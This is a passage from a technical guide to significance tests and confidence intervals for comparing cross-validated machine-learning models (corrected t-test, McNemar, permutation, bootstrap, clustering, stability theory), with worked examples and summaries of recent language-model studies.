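Their other task, predicting whether a peptide binds to a protein, used only five folds. With a frozen language model and a small trained network on top, the values of d were between 2.5 and 3.6, yet none of the differences were significant. By the standard formula, these values give a corrected t of about 3.7 to 5.4, and p-values of 0.02 to 0.006. An adjustment for the number of comparisons then raised the p-values above the significance threshold. Without Nadeau and Bengio's correction, they would have been 0.005 or less before this adjustment, and might have stayed below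 the threshold after it.

With the correction, d has to exceed 1.04 for a difference to be significant with ten folds, and 1.86 with five. Both thresholds are above 0.8, the usual cutoff for a "large" effect, but that convention does not suit fold differences. Each fold difference is an average over a whole test fold, so a bigger data set makes their standard deviation smaller and d larger without either model getting better. In the running example, d is 0.80 for an improvement of about one point of accuracy.

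Lee and colleagues sometimes rely too heavily on d. When they tested binding on unfamiliar groups of proteins, HELM-BERT's lead over the two SMILES models had a d of 0.5 to 0.8 with the small trained network. They describe these effects as medium to large and conclude that HELM-BERT outperformed the other models, although the corrected p-values are about 0.3 to 0.5.

Feldman, Meher and Domeniconi (2026) used random subsampling, the design that Nadeau and Bengio had in mind, in *FineREX*. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to extract people, places and the relationships between them from court records on human smuggling. They had only 512 annotated passages, so they drew 30 random splits with 80% of the passages for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Their variance factor was 1/30 + 0.10/0.80 = 0.158.

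The validation set makes this factor slightly too large. In the derivation, ρ is the test set's share of all the data, here 0.1, which gives an extra term of 0.10/0.90 and a factor of 0.144. The larger factor widens the standard error by about 5%, which is harmless and makes the test slightly more conservative.

The fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.549 on relationships, compared with 0.234 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given only instructions and examples in its prompt. This difference would remain significant under any reasonable correction. The standard deviations of the two scores across splits were 0.038 and 0.049, so the standard deviation of their difference cannot exceed the sum, 0.087. Even at that maximum, the corrected t would be about 9. The two models had nearly identical precision, and Feldman and colleagues found no significant difference between them on that measure.

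The correction matters more with many repeats. In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026) tested whether large transformers pretrained on brain scans can predict people's cognitive scores. They ran 20 repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, which gives 200 differences per comparison, and applied the corrected test. Here the correction multiplies the standard error by 4.8.

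Their main finding holds under the corrected test. On scans from 955 people, predictions from a simple table of correlations between brain regions had a correlation of 0.393 with the true scores. Predictions from the internal representation of the scans in BrainLM, one of the pretrained models, reached at most 0.050. With the reported standard deviations, the corrected t for this gap is at least 5.

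The same study includes a closer comparison, in which BrainMass, another pretrained model, reached 0.452 and the simple method with the same input reached 0.504. If the two sets of fold scores were uncorrelated, t for this gap would be 5.8 without the correction and 1.2 with it. If their correlation were 0.8, which is plausible for two methods tested on the same people, t would be 12.9 without the correction and 2.7 with it. The gap would be significant in both cases without the correction, but with it, significance depends on how strongly the fold scores are correlated.

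The correction also assumes that the examples are independent. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent units for claims about new people. The correction doesn't account for this, because n_test/n_train is the same whether a researcher counts segments or people. Researchers can address the problem by keeping each group on one side of every split. Marraffini and colleagues did this with data from 955 people by keeping family members together. Feldman and colleagues split their court passages at random, so passages from the same case could be in both the training and test sets, and their scores may overstate how well the model does on new cases.

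## Tests on individual predictions, and the bootstrap

In the running example, the corrected t-test uses only the ten per-fold differences, although cross-validation produced a prediction from each procedure for all 2,000 examples. A researcher can also compare the procedures example by example, which requires no extra training and works for scores such as F1. But the 2,000 results come from the same overlapping training sets as the ten differences, so the dependence problem remains.

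### McNemar's test

When two models label the same examples, any difference in accuracy comes from the examples that exactly one of them gets right. Quinn McNemar introduced a test based on this idea in 1947, according to a guide to model evaluation by Raschka. The researcher first sorts the examples into a table. For the running example, with the models' shared successes and failures invented like the rest of the data, it is:

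| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 1,673 | 27 |
| **A wrong** | 49 | 251 |

A is right on 1,700 examples (85.0%) and B on 1,722 (86.1%). The models agree in being right or wrong on 1,924 examples, which add nothing to the difference. If A and B were equally accurate, each of the other 76 would be as likely to favour one as the other. Write b for the number that only B gets right and c for the number that only A gets right. Then b − c has a mean of zero and a variance of about b + c, so the test statistic is

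z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (49 − 27) / √76 = 2.52,

and p is about 0.012. Stata's *approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) gives the same statistic in squared form. Dietterich first subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c, a *continuity correction* that allows for the fact that counts change in whole steps. This lowers z to 2.41 and raises p to 0.016.

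An exact version of the test gives the probability that 76 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 49 to 27, which is also about 0.016. This version is better when b + c is small, and it is now common. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses it to compare that model with Llama.

Pairing greatly affects the result here. Separate 95% intervals for the two models run from 83.4% to 86.6% for A and from 84.6% to 87.6% for B, so they overlap heavily. A test that treated the two scores as coming from different examples would give a z of only 1.0.

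The same table provides a confidence interval. The standard error of the accuracy difference is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n,

which is 0.435 points here, so the interval is 0.25 to 1.95 points. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, built paired intervals from McNemar tables after fine-tuning seven large language models on Arabic. They tested each model on 100 questions in each of six other languages. Among the models that were already strong, the only clear gain was DeepSeek-V3.1's six points in Amharic.

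By the formula above, the interval for a six-point gain on 100 questions excludes zero only if the original model got at most one question right that the other model got wrong. If the disagreements split seven to one, the interval excludes zero, but the exact test gives p = 0.07. The normal approximation is unreliable with so few disagreements.

*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared a support vector machine with XLM-RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, on 546 patient descriptions. Their accuracies differed by 1.28 points, or seven patients, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.470 after adjustment for several comparisons). This result does not show that the two are equally accurate, though the paper may well be right to conclude that the support vector machine, which needs much less computation, is a defensible choice.

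### Why it nearly matches the uncorrected t-test

McNemar's test gives z = 2.52 for the pooled out-of-fold predictions, and the uncorrected fold t-test gave t = 2.54. Their standard errors are 0.435 and 0.433 points. The p-values differ more (0.012 and 0.03) because the t-test accounts for estimating its standard error from only ten numbers.

The true variance of the mean difference has three parts, which come from single examples (σ²), pairs of examples in the same fold (ω) and pairs in different folds (γ). McNemar's test estimates only the σ² term. The t-test also includes the ω term, because variation between the trained models makes the fold differences vary more. The two tests match because both omit the γ term, and this omission causes the excess false positives.

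On average, the t-test's variance estimate exceeds McNemar's by about (ω − γ)/k. The two estimates nearly agree in the running example because the fold differences have a standard deviation of 1.37 points, and sampling 200 examples at a time for one fixed pair of models would produce 1.38. Either ω and γ are both close to zero, or they are large and roughly equal, since a shift common to all ten folds does not affect the spread of the differences. If the fold differences had a correlation of 0.1, as the corrected t-test assumes, the true standard error would be about 1.45 times the estimate, which would make z 1.74 and p about 0.08.

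*Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* reports false-positive rates for the fold t-test and for a z-test that estimates its variance from individual out-of-fold losses. For right-or-wrong scores, the z-test is almost the same as McNemar's test on pooled predictions. Both used ten folds and a 5% level:

| Comparison with no true difference | Fold t-test | Test on pooled predictions |
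|---|---|---|
| Decision tree and nearest neighbour, artificial data (EXP6) | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Logistic regression and majority vote, uninformative inputs | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| Decision tree and nearest neighbour, printed letters | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| Two identical neural networks, handwritten digits | 9.0% | 9.0% |

The rates in the last row are rough because they come from only 100 data sets. Using individual predictions lowered the rate on the letter data, but it stayed above 5% in all four comparisons. Both tests did keep to 5% on Dietterich's simulated errors, where no model is trained and γ is zero.

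Another approach computes McNemar's squared statistic in each fold, sums the ten values and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom. The same study advises against this because the ten statistics are correlated. The method had few false positives in the study's experiments, at most 3.9%, but squaring discards the direction of each difference, so a fold that favours A adds to the total just as a fold that favours B does. In the running example, if each fold has seven or eight of the 76 disagreements, the total with continuity correction is about 8.6 and p is above 0.5, so the test gives almost no sign of B's small but consistent advantage.

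### Permutation tests and F1

McNemar's test compares accuracy, which can miss differences that matter when one class is rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 examples belong to a rare class. Model A finds 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while model B finds 65 and raises 35. Both make 70 errors, so b equals c and z is zero, but F1 for the rare class is 0.59 for A and 0.65 for B.

F1 has no per-example version to put into a t-test or a McNemar table. In terms of counts it is

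F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of true cases found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. How much one more correct call adds depends on all the other calls. Averages over folds also differ from the score on the pooled predictions. If one fold has a single true case, correctly found with no false alarms, and another has one found, four false alarms and four missed, their F1 scores are 1.0 and 0.2, with an average of 0.6. On the pooled counts, F1 is 0.33. Researchers should choose between these two definitions before testing anything.

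A *paired permutation test* works for any score that a program can compute from a list of predictions:

1. Compute the observed score difference between B and A.
2. For each example, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two models' predictions for that example.
3. Recompute both scores from the complete lists and record the new difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. The two-sided p-value is the share of recorded differences at least as far from zero as the observed one, with 1 added to both the count and the total.

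The permutation test's null hypothesis is that swapping the two models' names on any example would not change the probabilities of the possible outcomes. This is stricter than equal overall scores, because two models with the same F1 can still make different kinds of error. For accuracy, swaps change the result only on examples where exactly one model is right, so the permutation test is equivalent to the exact McNemar test and gives the same p-value, 0.016.

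Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a ratio in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* They fine-tuned small Qwen models on questions about Bangladeshi law, then divided the number of Bangla questions answered mostly in English by the number answered with any visible text. Fine-tuning changed both counts. For the smallest model, the ratio went from 819 out of 1,540 to 12 out of 1,747. The team recomputed the whole ratio after each of 200,000 random swaps and found p < 0.001.

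### The paired bootstrap

The *bootstrap* imitates drawing new test sets by resampling the one at hand. In its paired form, it produces a confidence interval for the difference between two models:

1. Make one row for each example, containing the true label, A's prediction and B's prediction.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute both models' scores on the drawn rows and record B's score minus A's.
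4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 10,000 times.
5. Sort the recorded differences. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% are the ends of a 95% interval.

Keeping both predictions in one row preserves the pairing. If the researcher drew separate rows for A and B, an easy sample could raise one score and not the other, and the interval would be far too wide. In the running example, the bootstrap interval for accuracy will be close to the formula's 0.25 to 1.95 points. F1 has no such simple formula, but the same procedure works if the program computes F1 in step 3.

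The bootstrap adds no information about rare cases. If a class has only five examples, about 0.7% of the resamples contain none of them, which leaves that class's F1 undefined. The other resamples reuse the same few examples, so the interval's reliability depends on how typical those examples are.

Researchers in language technology adopted these methods early because many of the field's scores are not averages. Alexander Yeh recommended randomization tests for precision, recall and F-scores in 2000. In 2004, Philipp Koehn proposed the paired bootstrap for machine translation, where the usual score, BLEU, combines counts from the whole test set.

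Recent studies often report both McNemar's test and the bootstrap, and the two rarely disagree on accuracy. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* reached the same conclusion with both for three of four model pairs. The exception was Gemini against Grok, where the bootstrap interval of 0.4 to 3.9 points excluded zero but McNemar's adjusted p-value was 0.104. The p-value was 0.035 before adjustment, so the disagreement came only from the correction for multiple comparisons.

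### Fixed models and pooled predictions

Suppose the table with 49 and 27 came from 2,000 new examples that neither model had trained on. McNemar's test would then be a sound way to compare the two trained models, and if the examples were independent, its standard error would account for all the relevant variation. The company choosing a complaint classifier could rely on the result until it retrained the models.

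*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) justifies McNemar's test by noting that all the models answered the same fixed examples. That is enough to compare those trained models, but not the procedures that produced them.

Dietterich stated this limit and advised using McNemar's test to compare procedures only when little variation is expected between training sets and seeds. He still recommended it for procedures that take too much computation to run more than once, because it was the only one of his five tests that had an acceptable false-positive rate and needed just one run of each procedure.

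Pooled out-of-fold predictions are harder to interpret. In the running example, ten trained models each made 200 of B's predictions. McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap treat these models as one fixed model that never saw the test examples, although nine of the ten trained on any given example. The result therefore does not directly support a claim about the released model, and it omits variation that a claim about the training procedure must account for. It can be a good approximation when training is very stable, but you can't tell from the table alone whether training is that stable.

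### Four methods called the bootstrap

A paper that reports "a bootstrap test" may have used any of several methods, which account for different kinds of variation.

| What the researcher resamples | Training runs needed | What the interval leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, with the models fixed | None | Variation between training sets and seeds |
| The k fold differences | None | The covariance between folds |
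| Splits or data, for Nadeau and Bengio's pseudo-bootstrap | Many | Part of the variance, unless corrected |
| The whole data set, followed by retraining | Very many | Little in principle, but duplicates can distort the scores |

Bootstrapping the fold differences assumes that they are independent, though not that they follow a particular distribution. With ten folds, it is more likely than the t-test to find a significant difference. In the running example, the bootstrap standard error is √(16.9/100) = 0.411 points, compared with 0.433 for the t-test. The percentile interval also lacks the t distribution's allowance for small samples, so it runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.9 points. Even with ten independent, normally distributed differences, a test based on this interval would give a false positive about 10% of the time, rising to more than 20% at a correlation of 0.1.

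Nadeau and Bengio's *pseudo-bootstrap* was another attempt to estimate the variance by resampling. It also gave too many false positives, and Nadeau and Bengio proposed a corrected version. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* left both versions out of its experiments because Nadeau and Bengio had found that they needed more computation and had less statistical power than the corrected resampled t-test.

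Resampling the data and retraining is the only one of the four methods that imitates the whole experiment. The researcher repeatedly draws 2,000 examples with replacement and runs the complete comparison on them. With 200 resamples, ten-fold cross-validation of two procedures takes 4,000 fine-tuning runs instead of 20. This many runs is practical for logistic regression, but few teams will pay for them with a language model.

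Duplicates are a less obvious problem. A resample of 2,000 contains only about 1,264 different examples (63%), and the rest are copies. If the researcher divides the resample into ten folds at random, about 59% of the test entries have an identical copy in the training set. (A typical entry has one other copy on average, and each copy has a 90% chance of landing in another fold, which gives 1 − e^−0.9.) A large fine-tuned model can memorise such examples, which makes its score too high. If B memorises better than A, the comparison will be biased towards B.

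One remedy is to assign folds by original example, so that all copies of an example are in the same fold. Another is to train on the resample and test on the 37% of examples it omits. Either way, the models learn from fewer distinct examples than in the original experiment, which matters if the learning curves are still steep.

### Several examples from one source

McNemar's test, the permutation test and the bootstrap all assume that the examples are independent, but text examples often aren't. Ten complaints from one customer share a writing style, and twenty questions about one document share its subject. If B handles that style or subject better than A, its advantage shows up across the whole group, so the researcher has less evidence than the same number of independent examples would provide.

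*MameLoshnLM* applies McNemar's exact test to lemmatization, the task of reducing words to their dictionary forms, with single tokens as the unit. Tokens in one sentence share a context, and the same Yiddish word can recur throughout a text. A model that has learned one frequent word may therefore get dozens of tokens right, and treating those as independent successes would make the p-values too small.

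The usual remedy is to work with groups, or *clusters*. To get a clustered standard error, the researcher adds up the deviations from the mean difference within each cluster before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (eᵢ − ē) )² ],

where eᵢ is 1, 0 or −1 for example i, as before, and ē is the average. If each cluster contains one example, this is the ordinary paired standard error. If the examples in a cluster tend to favour the same model, their deviations reinforce one another and the standard error grows.

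Suppose the running example's 2,000 examples came from 200 authors with ten each, and any two eᵢ from the same author had a correlation of 0.1. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, z would fall from 2.52 to 1.83, and p would rise to about 0.07. These figures don't account for the dependence between folds.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions. The correct standard error of a single model's score was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one, depending on cluster size and how closely the questions in a cluster were related. The effect on a difference between two models can be smaller, because a document that is equally hard for both favours neither.

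That cancellation can mislead a researcher who handles clusters with a statistical model instead. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a model in which each subject area could raise or lower all the language models' scores by the same amount. This did little for the comparisons between language models, since a shared shift cancels in every difference. To capture documents on which B has a particular advantage, the statistical model has to let the difference vary between clusters, as the formula above does.

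Resampling methods need only a small change. A cluster bootstrap draws whole documents or authors with replacement and keeps all their examples. A cluster permutation test decides at random, once per group, whether to swap the two models' labels. Mahadi and colleagues used this test on 200 bar-exam questions, swapping the labels of the original and fine-tuned models for whole questions. Each question appeared in two languages and under three ways of supplying legal text, which gave 1,200 results per model. The models answered every version three times, and the team counted a result as correct only if all three answers were right.

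| Model size (parameters) | Change in correct results, out of 1,200 | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | +169 | below 0.001 |
| 2 billion | +94 | below 0.001 |
| 4 billion | −25 | 0.266 |

The gains for the two smaller models are convincing even when the 200 questions are the unit of analysis. But the three runs per condition varied only the generation of answers, so the test compares one fine-tuned model of each size with its original. The team added these tests after looking at the results, which matters little for p-values this small.

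Clustered tests need a reasonable number of clusters. With five documents, a permutation test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/32 = 0.0625, however many questions each document has. One can also treat the ten folds as clusters, but this amounts to resampling the fold differences and leaves out the covariance between folds.

Clustering the test also does not correct the bias from a split that puts related examples in both the training and test sets. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers on 2,064 retinal scans from 820 patients. When they split by image, more than three quarters of the test images came from patients who also had images in the training set. Accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than with a split by patient, well within the variation between runs. The leak could easily have inflated accuracy more on other data, and a larger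 standard error would not have removed that bias.

### Keeping the predictions

All these tests require the individual predictions, which many training scripts discard after computing a score. Daga and Ramu wanted to compare two versions of their pipeline on photographs of birds. Both versions were tested on the same images, so McNemar's test would have been suitable. But the earlier version had saved only overall scores, so they had to compare averages over a few runs instead.

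The overall scores cannot replace the table, because they determine b − c but not b + c. In the running example, accuracies of 85.0% and 86.1% give a b − c of 22. If B got everything right that A did, b + c would also be 22 and z would be 4.7, which is very strong evidence of a difference. If the two models had no errors in common, b + c would be 578 and z would be 0.9, which is almost no evidence.

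Saved outputs also let researchers check whether the result depends on how they score unreadable answers. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) compared an original model with a fine-tuned version, using 10,000 bootstrap resamples and the exact McNemar test. On one set of 750 claims, the original model gave no readable verdict for 281, while the fine-tuned model always gave one. The original looked better when each model was scored only on the claims it had answered, but the difference was not significant on the claims both had answered (p = 0.511). The study also reported results with unreadable answers counted as errors. On a Spanish data set, the fine-tuned model was significantly better under all three scoring rules.

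For a cross-validated comparison, the file should have one row per example with the true label, both predictions, the fold, the seed and any document or author identifier. The file is very small, and recreating it later could mean repeating all twenty fine-tuning runs.

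## Confidence intervals that rely on stability

In the running example, the McNemar table gave a 95% interval of 0.25 to 1.95 points for B's advantage, but the calculation falsely assumed that one fixed pair of models made all the predictions. *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation* (Austern and Zhou, 2020) and *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) show when such an interval is valid even though that assumption is false. Both papers require training to be stable, which roughly means that replacing one training example hardly changes the results.

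### How stability replaces independence

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent measurements is approximately normal. Out-of-fold results are not independent, but Bayle and colleagues prove that their average can behave in much the same way. The argument starts from the individual results eᵢ (1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is, otherwise 0) and has three steps:

1. From each eᵢ, subtract the true advantage of the pair of trained models that labelled the example, which is that pair's average advantage on new examples.
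2. The remainder depends on example i and on the training set. If training is stable, another training set of the same size would leave almost the same remainder for that example.
3. The remainder is therefore close to a function of example i alone. The examples are independent, so the average of the remainders is approximately normal.

The researcher can estimate the variance from the spread of the individual results. One way is to compute the variance of eᵢ within each fold and average the ten values. Another is to compute a single variance over all 2,000 results. With σ̂ as the square root of either estimate, the 95% interval is

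d̄ ± 1.96 σ̂/√n.

In the running example, both estimates give a σ̂ of 0.195 and a standard error of 0.435 points, so the interval is again 0.25 to 1.95. For right-or-wrong scores, the second estimate has the same formula as the one from the McNemar table. The theorem also covers other scores that average a loss over examples, such as log loss, but not F1.

### What the interval covers

The target of this interval is the average true advantage of the k pairs of models that cross-validation trained:

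R = (1/k) Σⱼ [acc(Bⱼ) − acc(Aⱼ)],

where Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the models trained without fold j, and acc is their accuracy on an unlimited supply of new examples. R is an odd thing to want to know. It changes when the researcher reshuffles the folds, and it describes ten pairs of models that the researcher will probably delete.

The choice of target helps explain why the interval does not contradict Bengio and Grandvalet's impossibility theorem, which concerns the variance of d̄. The interval instead depends on the variance of the gap between d̄ and R. If an unusual training sample makes all ten versions of B better than usual, d̄ and R rise together and the gap stays about the same.

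The 2020 results also assume stability, while the impossibility theorem applies to any procedure. These results are asymptotic, meaning that coverage approaches 95% as the data set grows but is not guaranteed to reach it at 2,000 examples. Finite-sample guarantees exist but are too loose to be useful. When Bayle and colleagues tried one on ridge regression, its narrowest interval was 91 times wider than the widest from their own method.

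Their method did well in experiments on particle-physics and flight-delay data, with data sets of 700 to 11,000 examples. Intervals for a single procedure covered the target close to 95% of the time. In comparisons of two procedures, their test kept the false-positive rate below 5% and had more power than the corrected t-test or the 5×2 test. But the team had chosen stable settings, with strong regularisation and shallow trees. With a less regularised neural network and deeper trees, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% for every test except one based on a single train/test split.

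The same unstable models still gave good intervals when the researchers assessed each one alone. Only the comparison failed.

### Two stable procedures, one unstable comparison

Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, explain how this can happen. Let h(z, D) be the difference between the two procedures' losses on a test example z after both have trained on D, a set of n examples. Let D′ be the same set with one example replaced. They define three quantities:

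- *Loss stability*, γ(h), is the average squared change in h(z, D) when D′ replaces D, after subtracting from each loss difference its average over all test examples. A small value means stable training. This γ is unrelated to the between-fold covariance γ.
- *The variance* σ²(h) measures how much the loss difference varies from one test example to another, once it has been averaged over training sets.
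- *Relative loss stability* is the ratio r = nγ(h)/σ²(h).

The central limit theorem holds if r goes to zero as n grows. For a single procedure, h is its loss, and σ²(h) normally stays well above zero because some examples are always harder than others, so a small γ(h) is enough. In a comparison, the same examples are hard for both procedures, so most of that variation cancels. If their predictions converge as the training set grows, σ²(h) goes to zero, and γ(h) has to shrink faster than σ²(h).

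The paper proves that this can fail when comparing two Lassos with slightly different penalties. The Lasso is a form of linear regression with a penalty that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. The failure can occur even when the relationship is truly linear, the inputs are independent and normal, and the noise is normal. The only other requirement is that at least one input has no effect on the outcome.

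| | One Lasso | Two Lassos | Two ridge regressions (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ²(h) | Stays above zero | Shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² | Shrinks like 1/n² |
| γ(h) | Shrinks faster than 1/n | Shrinks no faster than 1/n^2.5 | Shrinks like 1/n⁴ |
| r | Goes to zero | Grows at least like √n | Goes to zero |

The exponent of 2.5 is easiest to understand from soft-thresholding, a close relative of the Lasso that moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. Take an input with no real effect:

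1. Its estimated coefficient is a random number of order 1/√n, about the same size as the threshold below which the method sets it to zero.
2. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two versions differ by an amount of order 1/n. If it is below, both are zero and they don't differ at all.
3. Replacing one training example moves the estimate by about 1/n, which carries it across the threshold with a probability of order 1/√n.
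4. The average squared change is therefore about 1/n² × 1/√n, or 1/n^2.5.

Multiplying by n gives 1/n^1.5, which shrinks more slowly than the 1/n² of σ²(h). More data therefore make r worse.

Bayle, Janson and Mackey checked the consequences in simulations with ten inputs, six of which had no effect, and samples of 100 to 100,000 examples. The intervals were accurate for a single Lasso but covered the true difference between two Lassos much less often than they should have. The errors still looked normally distributed, but their variance was larger than estimated. Choosing the penalty by inner cross-validation, as most people would in practice, did not help.

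A safer alternative to the paired interval requires only that each procedure is stable by itself. The researcher computes a separate 97.5% interval for each procedure's accuracy. The lower limit for B's advantage is then B's lowest plausible accuracy minus A's highest, and the upper limit is B's highest minus A's lowest. This interval is wider because it loses the benefit of pairing. In the running example, it would run from −2.4 to 4.6 points, about four times as wide as the paired interval. In the soft-thresholding simulations, it was wider by several orders of magnitude.

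### Nearly identical fine-tuning recipes

These proofs concern linear models, and Bayle, Janson and Mackey make no claims about other methods. Nobody has shown that fine-tuned language models behave like the Lasso. The proofs also do not settle whether an unstable comparison always gives invalid intervals.

Stability is still a concern when two recipes differ only slightly, for example when one has a slightly higher weight decay. Such recipes will agree on nearly every example, and many of their disagreements will be on borderline cases. A classifier's label changes abruptly when a score crosses a threshold, much as a Lasso coefficient does, so one training example could determine which recipe gets a borderline case right.

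The paired interval is narrowest in these cases. Suppose the two recipes disagree on only 20 of 2,000 examples, and B is right on 15 of them and A on 5. The interval is 0.06 to 0.94 points, so the difference is significant. If another training set would produce a different 20 disagreements, the theory does not guarantee that this interval is wide enough.

The formal condition is very strict for accuracy. In the running example, σ²(h) is at most about 0.038 and each model trains on 1,800 examples. For r to be below 1, replacing one training example must change the comparison on fewer than about one in 47,000 test examples. With a fixed number of folds, Bayle and colleagues also prove normality under a weaker condition. Apart from a shift common to all examples, the loss difference on each example must vary little between training sets compared with how much the loss differences vary across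 examples.

A team can get a rough idea of whether the comparison is stable by running cross-validation twice with different folds. Every example then has two values of eᵢ from different training sets. If the same examples favour B both times, the disagreements are mostly a stable feature of the two recipes. If the two sets of values are nearly uncorrelated, the comparison is unstable. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the two training sets share about 90% of their examples. This check is also a black-box test, meaning it only runs a procedure and observes the results, and Luo and Barber cite a proof that such tests face fundamental limits in confirming that a procedure is stable.

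Comparisons of very different models are probably safer, since each model will have its own strengths and σ²(h) will stay larger. But their stability is also an assumption.

### From the trained models to the procedures

Most papers want to claim that B is the better procedure, which requires an interval for the expected value of R instead of R itself. The extra uncertainty comes from the training data. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, separate the two ways in which an example affects the cross-validation average: through its own result when it is in the test fold, and through the models it helps to train. Call the first effect u and the second w, with w scaled by the size of the training set. For k-fold cross-validation, the main part of the variance is then

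Var(d̄) ≈ [Var(u) + Var(w) + 2 Cov(u, w)]/n.

The interval for the ten trained pairs uses only Var(u). If w had the same variance as u and were uncorrelated with it, including Var(w) would raise the standard error in the running example from 0.435 to 0.615 points, and the interval would include zero.

Austern and Zhou provide an interval that includes all three terms, under stricter stability conditions. To estimate the variance, the researcher runs cross-validation on half the data, then swaps in one example from the other half, runs it again and records how much the average changes. The researcher repeats this for every example in that half. With 2,000 examples and ten folds, comparing two procedures takes about 20,000 fine-tuning runs instead of 20.

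A cleverer test could not avoid both the cost and the assumptions, because of the limit that Luo and Barber proved for black-box tests. With N labelled examples and a training size of n, the power of an assumption-free comparison at level α is at most about

α(1 + Δ/Δₘₐₓ)^(N/n),

where Δ is the true difference between the procedures and Δₘₐₓ is the largest difference possible between any two models. In the running example, N/n is 2,000/1,800. If Δₘₐₓ is 100 points, a true difference of 1.1 points gives a power of at most 5.1%, barely better than ignoring the data and reporting a difference at random 5% of the time. Even a difference of 100 points would give only about 11%. For 80% power at 1.1 points, N would have to be at least 250 times n, or about 450,000 labelled examples.

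A test can avoid this bound only by assuming very strong stability. The bound still applies if the test only has to work for procedures where deleting one of the 1,800 training examples changes whether the model is right on at most one in 900 test examples.

The corrected t-test can have more power than the bound allows, because it does not guarantee its false-positive rate for every procedure.

### Nested cross-validation

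Bates and colleagues tried to measure the missing uncertainty directly. In one of their simulations, a logistic regression with 1,000 inputs trained on only 90 examples, and intervals from the individual losses missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide. Their remedy, *nested cross-validation*, works like this for ten folds:

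1. Set one fold aside. Run cross-validation on the other nine and record the average error.
2. Train a model on all nine folds and test it on the fold set aside.
3. Square the gap between the two results, and subtract an estimate of how much of it comes from chance in the test fold.
4. Do this for every fold, preferably with several random divisions of the data, and average.

The fold set aside is not used in the inner cross-validation, so it gives an independent check on how far a cross-validation average tends to be from the true error of the model trained on the same data. The impossibility theorem does not apply, because it concerns estimates from a single ordinary cross-validation. Bates and colleagues prove that their estimate of the mean squared error is unbiased, but not that the resulting interval has the right coverage.

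To compare two procedures, a researcher could use eᵢ in place of the loss. Bates and colleagues expected their method to be useful for choosing between models but did not test this. The method limits the standard error to between one and √k times the ordinary one, or between 0.435 and 1.38 points in the running example. B's advantage may or may not be significant, depending on where in that range the standard error falls. Finding out would take 200 fine-tuning runs for each random division of the data.

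### How the intervals perform in a benchmark

Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared 13 confidence interval methods on 19 tabular data problems. For most of the problems, they generated 500 data sets at each of several sizes from 100 to 10,000 examples and counted how often each 95% interval contained the true error.

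On data sets of 100 and 500 examples, nested cross-validation and Nadeau and Bengio's conservative Z had very accurate coverage, with intervals only slightly too wide. Bayle and colleagues' interval and the corrected resampled t interval also passed the initial screening, which required average coverage of at least 85%. Bayle and colleagues' interval did noticeably worse on small data sets with leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single example. A single split with 90% of the data for training was also reliable, but its intervals were much wider.

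The 5×2 interval did worse. For random forests, its average coverage was about 90% on small data sets and fell sharply as the data sets grew. The models trained on half the data were less accurate than the final one, and the intervals became too narrow to cover the difference. For the other models, coverage settled near 95% only with about 5,000 examples or more. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues also found that Austern and Zhou's original formula made intervals about 1.4 times too wide, and corrected the formula.

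Every method did badly on three of the data problems, all regression tasks with extreme outliers, heavy tails or strongly correlated inputs. Coverage improved considerably with a loss that limits the effect of outliers. Outliers affect accuracy less, because each example counts for at most one error.

The benchmark suggests that intervals for a single procedure's error are reliable, at least on tabular data. It did not test intervals for the difference in error between two procedures, and the Lasso results show that good coverage for each procedure does not guarantee good coverage for the difference.

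## Random seeds, failed runs and tuning

The stability conditions concern the effect of changing one training example. A fine-tuned model can also differ quite a lot between runs on the same training examples, because each run depends on its random seed. The seed sets the starting weights of the new classification layer, the order of the training examples, and the units that dropout switches off at each step to limit overfitting.

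*BanglishDepYT* fine-tuned SahajBERT, a Bengali language model, with ten random seeds, using the same 700 comments for training and the same 150 for testing each time. F1 ranged from 74.7% to 82.7%.

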